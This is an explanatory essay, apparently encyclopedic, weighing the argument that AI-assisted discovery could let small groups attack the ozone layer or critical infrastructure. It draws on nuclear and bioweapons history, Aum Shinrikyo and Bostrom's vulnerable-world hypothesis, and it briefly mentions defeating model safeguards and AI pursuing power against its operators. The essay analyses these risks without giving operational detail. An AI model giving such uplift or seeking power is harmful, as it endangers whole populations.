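# AI-assisted discovery and catastrophic attacks on the environment and infrastructure

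## The argument and the terms it uses

AI-assisted discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to generate, screen or develop ideas that its users would not have found themselves. Biologists use it to predict the structures of proteins, and materials scientists use it to look for new compounds. Several writers on AI safety and national security argue that people who want to do harm on a very large scale could use it too, and that it might enable them to carry out attacks that are infeasible today. The two main examples of possible targets are the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure endangers a population or an economy.

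The argument has no standard text. Authors tend to state the part that concerns them and leave the rest unspoken, so two people who both believe that AI could enable catastrophic attacks may disagree about nearly every step. In full, it needs five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of knowledge is the main thing that stops them.
3. Workable schemes exist that nobody has identified, and AI can find them.
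4. AI can help people carry a scheme out.
5. Defences will not adapt in time.

Premise 2 is that a lack of knowledge holds would-be attackers back more than any shortage of money, equipment or nerve. Premise 3 combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. Undiscovered schemes might exist but be beyond the reach of AI, or AI might produce thousands of ideas, none of which would work.

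### Four terms

*Uplift* is the increase in what a person or group can achieve with AI, compared with the other tools and help available to them. If someone bakes bread for the first time on a chatbot's advice, the uplift is how much better her loaf is than the one she would have made with a cookbook and a few videos. By this measure, a system that only repeats information found in any library gives little uplift, even if that information is alarming.

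A *material barrier* is a need for equipment, materials, money, labour, time or secrecy that knowledge alone does not meet. Descriptions of what one person can do with a technology can easily overlook such barriers. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the growth of destructive power by suggesting that a person with a rock in the Stone Age might harm five people, a person with a bomb a few hundred years ago might harm a hundred, and a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 might harm some 250,000. The last example omits the national programme that built the weapon.

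A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what would have to be true for them to succeed. For example, a shopkeeper might think that a passing teenager could take goods from the shelf by the door, but only while she is in the back room. That gives her a reason to move the shelf, but not to buy a safe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reserves the term for rigorous work on particular mechanisms, which excludes much of what people say about AI and catastrophe.

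A *novel route* is a way of causing mass harm that nobody has publicly identified or attempted. Finding one is different from making a known method easier to carry out, and whoever finds one may be able to use it where nobody is watching.

### Known attacks and novel routes

A known attack becomes easier when the people who want to attempt it lack the know-how (premise 2) and AI supplies enough of it for them to complete the work (premise 4). This requires no new discovery, so it can happen even if premise 3 is false.

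If only premise 3 holds, a novel route can still appear, perhaps in a government laboratory or on the screen of a chemist who wishes nobody any harm. Whether it then does damage depends on the other premises. Someone must want to use it and must manage to carry it out, with AI's help if the work is difficult, before anyone has prepared a defence. Premise 2 also applies, in a changed form. Not knowing the route was an obstacle by definition, but once it is known, the remaining material barriers must be low enough for the people in question. A terrorist cell could not use a new idea that requires a national space programme.

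One of the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a similar distinction based on skill, saying that AI might let non-experts make existing weapons and help experts make novel ones. If that is right, the two dangers come from different people, and a safeguard that keeps textbook knowledge from beginners would do little to stop experts.

The distinction also affects how much harm to expect. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the first two terms, while physical obstacles limit any rise in severity. Their judgement is about planning, and a novel route would matter most if it avoided those obstacles, because a small group's attempt could then have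 effects out of proportion to its means.

### Levels of harm

Writers who seem to disagree about this argument are often discussing events of very different size. It helps to keep four levels apart.

*Local damage* is confined to a site or a city. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, but the damage it did was local. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the neglected effect of AI on small groups is in relatively simple attacks on chosen targets, not in catastrophic destruction.

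*National disruption* means that a country temporarily loses services on which its population or economy depends. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists, among possible "superweapons", a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin imagines a computer virus that is aimed at one nation's financial system but spreads through connected AI services until tens of millions of people cannot reach their money or essential services. The harm in this scenario extends beyond the national level, as it might in a real failure.

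*Global catastrophe* means death or deprivation across much of the world, from which humanity recovers. An engineered pandemic is the usual example. A worldwide loss of ozone would also qualify if it were severe enough and people could cause it.

"Extinction" is the death of everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans. "Existential risk" is broader, and Hendrycks and his co-authors use it for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia in which many people are still alive.

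Evidence about one level of harm rarely settles a question about another. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a 2025 profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats AI-enabled cyberattacks as a serious danger but finds that even the most damaging would come nowhere near causing extinction. They could contribute to it only indirectly, for instance by triggering the use of nuclear weapons. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, wrote in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation. They added that this might reflect only the technology of the day. A power company can take little reassurance from either judgement, because a blackout can be ruinous without threatening the survival of a nation or of humanity.

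At every level the argument is about people who use AI, and the five premises require a human who means to do harm. AI systems that act against their operators' wishes are a separate subject with its own literature. Martin calls catastrophes caused by human decisions "misuse" and those caused by an AI's own pursuit of power "accidents". Critch and Tsimerman ask who intended the killing, and allow for states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody.

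### Who has made the argument, and how strongly

The closest to a formal statement of the argument is AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page that the researcher Katja Grace and two colleagues last revised in August 2024 and still marked as incomplete ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They summarise the argument as follows. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them. AI will markedly speed up the development of such technologies and markedly widen access to them. Therefore the development of AI poses an existential risk. This summary omits premise 5, about defences, which comes up only in an objection they list, that if AI adds to the world's supply of mental labour, it should speed up protective work as well. They also object that two versions of the argument identify an effect without establishing its size.

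Some of these versions need premises of their own. One, close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of inventions as balls in an urn, supposes that a technology may exist that gives small groups great destructive power and gives nobody else a matching defence. Another holds that large projects have always needed many workers and most people refuse to work on mass murder, so AI workers would remove a disadvantage that such projects have faced. This version hardly depends on premise 2, because AI supplies labour in it and so removes a material obstacle. Anyone who rejects the larger argument because knowledge is not the bottleneck still has to answer this version.

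The general idea is at least ten years old. An AI Impacts page quotes Holden Karnofsky, then a grant-maker, who wrote in 2016 that AI might speed up the creation of enormously powerful technologies and that the potential damage in the wrong hands was "nearly limitless". The same page quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in 2023 that AI would enable more people to wreak havoc.

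Also in 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues made a strong version of the argument that became one of the best known. They ranked the empowerment of malicious actors among the most severe threats of the coming decades. Their central case was biological. They cited an estimate that some 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They took the chance of an engineered pandemic to be proportional to the number of people with both the skills and the access, and concluded that AI assistants would raise the risk by orders of magnitude by giving the skills to orders of magnitude more people. This conclusion leaves out access. It follows only if skill is the scarce ingredient, which is premise 2, and if the newcomers can get the same equipment as the people already trained. They wrote much less about novel routes. They thought AI might help create dangerous technology that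 nobody can yet imagine, but offered no mechanism.

80,000 Hours discusses novel weapons at greater length, though cautiously. It notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima, which is a reason to doubt that any list of future weapons is complete. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from unforeseen human-caused risks, which is his considered judgement rather than a measurement. It also cites a survey of AI researchers in which 73% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. It acknowledges in a note that the answers do not show whether respondents thought this was likely or only that it would be very bad.

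In its profile, 80,000 Hours concedes that terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have AI systems capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and powerful governments will probably control such systems. Theft, openly released models and tricks that defeat a model's safeguards could all change this. If 80,000 Hours is right, the people who most want to cause mass harm are mostly not the people best placed to discover new ways of doing it. The discovery half of the argument then applies first to states, which already have experts.

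Writers on national security tend to expect that states will hold any novel weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this expectation to a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, both of which list novel weapons of mass destruction among the things advanced AI might produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise refers to "unknown unknowns" that could upset the balance between great powers. An undated forum post, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, extends the concern beyond states. It argues that AI research will find cheaper and more lethal means of destruction, that the price of the software will fall, and that without government intervention the means of mass killing will spread.

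Generous and colleagues give a reason for premise 3 that most other authors leave out. AI makes attempts easier, so where it is also easy to check whether an answer works, a nation can make an enormous number of attempts and needs only one to succeed. They write that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together might find, and they see no way to know without trying. They are even more pessimistic about defences, having found no satisfactory response to a world in which very many people can create potent threats. Their reasoning is persuasive for code-breaking, where a computer can test a candidate in moments, but it applies less easily to anything whose success depends on how the atmosphere or a national power grid behaves.

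Official reviews focus more on known weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts, but that developing them still required substantial expertise and resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recorded that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop such weapons. Being unable to rule out this help does not show that the models provide it.

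Ozone is almost absent from this literature. 80,000 Hours, AI Impacts, and Critch and Tsimerman never mention it, and a search found no text that names ozone depletion as something AI might help people cause. The closest matches treat ozone depletion as an industrial accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the early research on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted them. PromptRiskDB's *Environmental risk*, part of an online catalogue of AI risks, uses the same history as an example of an industrial side effect that governments had to manage. The nearest case of deliberate environmental harm is malicious geoengineering, the hostile use of large-scale intervention in the climate. RAND examined it alongside nuclear war and pathogens in a study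 of extinction risk, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The ozone example is therefore an extension of the general argument, and its proponents have yet to publish a threat model for it.

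## Why people who want mass harm have usually lacked the skill

Private groups have seldom tried to kill on a very large scale with advanced weapons, and the known attempts fell far short. One explanation is that the same person rarely has both the ability and the desire to do it. Amodei bases his case about misuse on this explanation in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The explanation bears on premises 1 and 2 together: some people want mass harm, and they are held back mostly by not knowing how to cause it.

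### Motive and ability

Amodei's argument starts from an essay written 25 years earlier by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put extreme destruction within reach of individuals, without large facilities or rare raw materials. Amodei takes from Joy the idea that destruction on this scale requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a great deal to lose. Amodei therefore suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work would break this link by giving the loner a virologist's abilities without a virologist's reasons for restraint.

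Amodei considers biology the worst case by far, but he extends the argument to any field in which great destruction is possible and currently takes a lot of skill and discipline. Joy assumed that the new technologies would need no large facilities, and where he is right, skill may well be what would-be attackers lack. The argument has little force for attacks that need a reactor or a fleet of aircraft, because giving everyone the equivalent of a doctorate would not give them the equipment.

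Amodei acknowledges that some skilled people have carried out attacks. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the letters containing a lethal bacterium that reached American offices in 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists among its members. Amodei answers that such people are rare and that their cases became famous because they were so unusual. Kaczynski is weak evidence against him, because a talent for mathematics is not the skill that mass killing requires. Ivins is stronger evidence, because he had the relevant expertise and, through his job, the access. But if he was responsible, he still did nothing on the scale that Amodei fears, and wanting to harm some people is a different motive from wanting to kill millions.

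A more general difficulty is that many terrorists are relatively well educated, as Amodei concedes in a footnote. One would not expect this if able people were less likely to want mass harm. He attributes it to selection. If an attack is so hard that only able people complete it, everyone who completes it will be able, however rare such people are among those who want to try. He predicts that if attacks were no longer difficult, less able people would carry them out too, as they already do with crimes that require little ability. This explanation works for attackers who succeeded, but less well for educated terrorists who failed or whom the police caught first. The difficulty of the attack did not select them, although recruiters who preferred capable people might have.

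The objection Amodei rates highest is that violent people might not use AI for a biological attack even if it could help them carry one out. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, does not suit the military fantasies of many killers, and takes months of patient work. Amodei adds that methods of murder seem to spread by imitation, since serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. If so, a method can be available for years without anyone using it, though a single notorious attack might also lead others to copy it.

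Amodei thinks all this is flimsy protection because motives change, ideological groups such as the hijackers of September 2001 have shown patience, and a very rare motive has to arise only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk of a major one is serious when added up over a few years and millions of people.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary critical of much of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that would-be mass killers are rare and mostly bad at it, since otherwise the world would already look very different. But he points out that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, meaning that a few events account for most of the total harm. A long run of feeble attempts is then poor evidence of safety, because the first competent one could do more damage than all the others together. This is a good reason not to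 extrapolate from the average attack, but the argument requires that a small group be physically able to cause the worst outcomes. Kempkey and colleagues doubted this because they expected physical obstacles to limit severity.

### An example with invented numbers

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Every figure in this example is invented, although the first matches the number of people that Hendrycks and colleagues thought capable of creating new pathogens. Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill for some catastrophic attack and that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

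30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

which amounts to a chance of about 3 per cent that even one such person exists. Now suppose that AI extends the skill to 30 million people:

30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 30

At least one capable attacker now almost certainly exists. Nobody has become more malicious, and yet the expected number has risen a thousandfold.

Skill may not be enough, however. If only one in 1,000 of these people can also obtain the equipment, materials, money and privacy that the attack needs, the expected number is

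30 × 1/1,000 = 0.03

and the world is back where it started. This is a little too favourable to the sceptic, because the original 30,000 presumably have laboratories already. If the material barriers stop only the newcomers, the original experts still contribute 0.03 and the newcomers add another 0.03. The risk doubles, which is worth worrying about but is nothing like a thousandfold increase.

So far we have assumed that experts are as likely as anyone else to want mass harm. Suppose instead that they are ten times less likely, as Amodei's argument implies, or ten times more likely, as someone might infer from how educated terrorists are. The rate among newcomers stays at one in a million.

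| How inclined the original 30,000 are | Expected attackers before AI | After AI, if skill is enough | After AI, if one newcomer in 1,000 can overcome the material barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As inclined as everyone else | 0.03 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Ten times less inclined | 0.003 | 30 | 0.033 |
| Ten times more inclined | 0.3 | 30.3 | 0.33 |

Experts' inclination to cause mass harm greatly changes the estimate of the threat before AI. It hardly changes the estimate after AI if skill is all an attacker needs, because newcomers far outnumber experts. If experts are unusually peaceable, as Amodei's correlation implies, decades without a catastrophic attack are evidence about experts and not about everybody else, so the past is less reassuring than it looks. If experts are instead unusually dangerous, most of the threat already exists, and AI adds only about a tenth to it once the material barriers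 apply.

The barriers matter more than the correlation. They reduce the final figure by a factor of about 90 to 900, depending on the row. Two people who agree entirely about human malice can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI if only one of them thinks the necessary equipment is easy to get.

The example is crude. It treats skill as something a person either has or lacks, whereas AI might supply half of what is needed. It also assumes that wanting to attack doesn't affect a person's ability to obtain equipment, although a fanatical organisation would try much harder than a loner who soon lost interest. Aum Shinrikyo alone is enough to establish Premise 1, but the arithmetic also requires the share of people who want mass harm, which nobody has measured. Amodei writes only that there may be a large number of them.

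### The Nth Country Experiment

Premise 2 is easier to examine because governments and at least one cult have left some evidence of which parts of the work they found difficult. The closest thing to a controlled test took place in the 1960s at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government. Its managers set out to see whether an "Nth country", the term officials used for whichever state might acquire the bomb next, could design one without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the publicly available parts of the official record.

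In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and unclassified computing help, but had to avoid all classified material. Their weapon had to be powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because in person they might have seen from an experienced designer's expression that they were making a mistake.

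The managers had expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The physicists picked the harder of two basic designs, partly because it appealed to them more as a problem. Two of the laboratory's reviewers later observed that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but a government might care more about quick results. In April 1967 the finished design underwent a "hypothetical test", in which nothing was detonated. After the young physicists' last briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

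Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* draws the usual lesson that a country's chances of getting a bomb were limited by access to material such as plutonium, not by scientific know-how. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, is not convinced that the design would have worked. Government censors blacked out most of the official evaluation, but in the parts that remain, the reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Frank's remark about Hiroshima became public decades later, as one participant's recollection. Wellerstein suspects that any explosion would have been much smaller than the one at Hiroshima.

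The documents posted in 2025 count slightly against him. Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But these are summaries by people who had seen the evaluation, which is still secret. The safest conclusion is that three able physicists produced a plausible design from open sources and that outsiders cannot tell how good it was.

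Even if the physicists' design was very good, it was only a design. An appendix to the official report estimated that a plant for making the plutonium would typically cost $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The physicists' work was therefore a tiny part of what the imaginary country would have had to do, and they had assumed that it also had the necessary workshops and explosives plants.

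The experiment is also limited evidence about skill, because it tested whether trained people needed secret information. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. It is unknown how three less able people would have done with the same library, and that question is more relevant if AI is to help people with little training. Dobson and his colleagues also noted that they had a large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos because they knew that a bomb could be built. Anyone pursuing a novel route would not know whether it could work.

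### Tacit knowledge

Frank had another reason to doubt that having a design would take a country very far. He told his audiences that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer than the public had assumed. After the war, people had believed in a secret of the atomic bomb that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Sociologists of science use the term *tacit knowledge* for skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. A cookbook can tell a beginner to knead dough until it feels right, but the beginner has to practice to learn what "right" feels like. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which is information in words or symbols that people can store and copy by impersonal means, such as documents or computer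 files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who designed them that tacit knowledge was crucial to the design work. They argued that if all design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, even if every document survived. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

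Later programmes had similar trouble, even with far better information. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Michael Aaron Dennis, 2013) describes several. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans, because they had to build an industry and work out its methods again for themselves. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, apparently with little effect on how soon Pakistan built its own. If the reports are right, Pakistan had both the design and the scarce material and still lacked something it needed.

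Livermore's own early history is the most instructive case for novel routes. When the American government founded the laboratory in 1952, its designers were well trained and had government money and access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, including classified information. Their first two tests failed when they tried to build weapons of a completely different kind, with new materials and techniques. One explosion did not bring down the tower that held the device. An AI system that proposed an untried method would put its users in a similar position, since nobody would have practised it.

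Dennis also reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, whereas the Nth Country team worked for only three. The difference is probably that the ten years teach judgement, especially the ability to tell what a small change in a design will do. This would fit the reviewers' view that the young physicists were too confident about the yield.

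Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop. The need for tacit knowledge can also decline over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Equipment manufacturers can thus reduce the skill that an attack requires without any help from AI, which makes old cases less reliable guides.

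### Biological programmes and the problem of organisation

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued most fully that the same obstacles apply to biology. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed former staff of the American and Soviet programmes and found that development was slow and expensive and rarely produced the expected results, however much a government invested. She describes the American programme as having made scientific progress but failed operationally.

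*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet scientists designed a weapon at an institute in Russia and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there received detailed protocols and samples, but they could not make the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise then took three more years of experiments. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

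Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not notice that they have it. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and is lost when the members separate. Some lies in how an organisation divides and manages its work. On this view, a weapons programme needs both skilled people and somebody to coordinate their work through every stage from the first idea to a usable weapon, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the earlier work.

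Secrecy makes the necessary skill harder to acquire. People learn from each other by talking freely and working side by side, and a group in hiding cannot allow much of either. It may also have to buy equipment from several suppliers to avoid attention, and incompatible parts then create new technical problems for people who were already struggling. In a 2012 article with the same main title as her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that these constraints affected small programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, in the same way as large ones, and that covert work made the constraints worse.

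Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI from Amodei. She thinks step-by-step instructions only add explicit knowledge, and a user without training cannot tell when they are wrong. Amodei anticipates part of this. He worries less about static instructions than about an AI system that talks an ordinary person through a long process and helps when something goes wrong, as technical support does. They disagree about how much of a skilled colleague's help can be given through conversation. The engineers at Stepnogorsk needed their colleagues in the room, which supports her view, but they were setting up production for a superpower, and a group that would settle for something smaller and cruder might need less help. Historical cases cannot settle the question because nobody in them had such an assistant, so answering it requires trials in which people attempt the work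 with and without AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the most important case for judging how a private group would fare. It wanted mass death, and it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Philipp Bleek, in a *CNS Issue Brief* for a centre that studies weapons proliferation, calls its biological programme the most extensive by any non-state group "unearthed to date", but the programme failed. The cult's chemists did produce the nerve agent that it released on the Tokyo subway, but that attack also fell far short of the cult's aims.

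Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former members, some of them in prison awaiting execution. The cult is almost an experiment, because the same organisation, with the same leaders and purpose, tried both chemical and biological weapons and got much further with the chemical ones. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, offered an explanation when he presented the study. Appropriately trained people making chemical weapons could follow a recipe, he said, whereas growing bacteria required "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written knowledge was a great help to trained people making chemical weapons, but much less help in growing bacteria, which depended on touch and experience.

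Amodei attributes Aum's failure to a lack of expertise. He notes that Seiichi Endo had studied virology at Kyoto University but still lacked the knowledge and resources to succeed. (Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader. Endo was its chief biologist, and the leader was Shoko Asahara.) Amodei thinks that the bar is now lower and that AI could lower it further. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives more weight to organisation and the effects of working in secret. Aum is one of the cases Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites to suggest that the mere threat of a police visit can make a group halt its work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy some of what it has made. AI advice might well have helped Endo with a failed experiment, but it is harder to see how it would have helped the cult deal with the police.

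Both readings have some support, and the interviews are an imperfect record because the members were describing their own crimes many years later. Bleek also reports that repeated failure did not deter the cult, which favours Amodei. The cult is the best-documented group of its kind, and it is a counterexample to the objection that would-be mass killers lose patience after a few months.

Aum and the nuclear cases together suggest that premise 2 is right about skill but too vague about which skill. Three physicists could sketch a weapon, but producing its material alone would have required several hundred workers. Stepnogorsk had the protocols, and Pakistan reportedly had the blueprints. All of them got design knowledge fairly easily. The delays and failures came later, in making things, coordinating people and, for the covert programmes, staying hidden. AI that is good at design would mostly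 relieve the shortage that mattered least. To change the outcome for a group like Aum, it would also have to help with production and management, or find a method that needed little of either.

### Plots that left no record

All of this rests on very few cases. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there is so little biological terrorism to analyse that one cult becomes a key piece of evidence. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the American anthrax letters of 2001. Historians know only about cases in which somebody attacked, somebody talked or the police found something, so the record leaves out people who considered an attack and quickly gave up.

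The missing cases could bias the evidence in either direction. Skilled attackers are harder to catch, as Amodei says of Kaczynski, so the known cases may include too few of them and make ability and motive look more opposed than they are. Abandoned plots would mean that more people want mass harm than the visible cases suggest, but would not show what stopped them. An AI assistant might enable someone who gave up for lack of knowledge to continue, but probably not someone who lacked money, equipment or nerve. Secret state programmes present the same problem on a larger scale. During the Second World War, the United States believed it was racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, although the Germans had decided against a comparable project.

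Catastrophic attacks may be rare because hardly anybody wants to carry them out, in which case it makes little difference that the barriers are low. Alternatively, a fair number of people may want to carry them out but lack the skill. Both explanations fit the record so far, but the spread of skill through AI would be far more dangerous if the second is true.

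## Whether AI can find workable schemes that people have missed

A group like Aum would have found it easier to use a method that needed little production or management. Premise 3 is that workable schemes remain undiscovered and that AI can find them. The arguments that such schemes exist come from philosophy and history. The evidence about AI comes from harmless problems, since no responsible researcher would publish the results of a search for harmful schemes.

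### The urn of inventions

The best-known discussion of undiscovered dangers is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and adds that people cannot put a drawn ball back.

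Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government might have closed every physics department, but some of the banned students would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Several cities would have been destroyed before anyone had the political will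 to confiscate glass and batteries.

The example is effective because Szilard could not have known beforehand which of these worlds he lived in. Physicists had to do the research to learn that nuclear bombs need a scarce material, and some later discoveries may come without a similar obstacle. The thought experiment also removes everything that slowed real weapons programmes, since connecting a battery doesn't require tacit knowledge or several hundred workers.

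Bostrom calls the existence of a black ball an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. His formal hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A commenter in the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)* worried that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, as though anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw a black ball, which Bostrom does not claim. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes.

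A moderately difficult scheme can still be a black ball if its effects are bad enough, so Premise 3 covers more than schemes as simple as a battery and a piece of glass. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same work could kill billions of people at once, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

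### Whether anything cheap is left to find

Physical limits may mean that no workable scheme remains to be found. The atmosphere weighs about five million billion tonnes, so a few people with little equipment could change it noticeably only if something multiplied their effort enormously, as happens when a germ spreads from person to person. Such processes are possible but uncommon. Governments also spent decades and vast sums on weapons research during the Cold War, so one might expect them to have found any cheap method in the fields they searched.

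The superpowers' failure to announce such a weapon is only modest evidence that none exists. A superpower has little reason to look for a weapon that any small group could copy, and strong reason to keep quiet if it finds one. A natural hazard can also go unnoticed for a long time. Chemists did not realise until the 1970s that refrigerant gases already in everyday use could damage the ozone layer. But that damage took the output of a worldwide industry, far more than a small group could produce.

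Generous and colleagues give a reason to expect that people have missed some ideas, citing research on how scientists' personal networks affect discovery. When the people who understand the separate parts of an innovation are several acquaintances apart, the innovation comes much later, sometimes more than a decade later. An AI system that has learned from both fields does not have to wait for the right two people to meet. These delays make it likely that useful combinations of existing knowledge are still unnoticed, though whether any of them is both catastrophic and cheap is a separate question.

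The forum post *AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses mostly on the risk from weapons whose cost lies mainly in technical expertise rather than materials. That focus makes sense for existing weapons, but the most dangerous new route would replace an expensive material or process with something ordinary. Nobody has given good evidence that such a route exists, though general arguments can't rule it out.

### Four stages of discovery

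If workable schemes exist, finding one means generating ideas, screening out the hopeless ones, testing the rest against reality, and developing whatever works into a plan with people, supplies and a sequence of steps. AI might be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a laboratory wants a better glue, that one idea in 1,000 would work, and that the laboratory can afford ten tests. If it picks ideas at random, the expected number of successes is

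10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

If AI increases the number of ideas from 1,000 to 100,000, the laboratory can still test only ten, so the expected number of successes remains 0.01.

Suppose instead that AI improves the screening, so that the laboratory keeps every good idea and discards 99 out of every 100 bad ones. From the original 1,000 ideas, about 11 survive, one of which works, and the expected number of successes becomes

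10 × 1/11 ≈ 0.9
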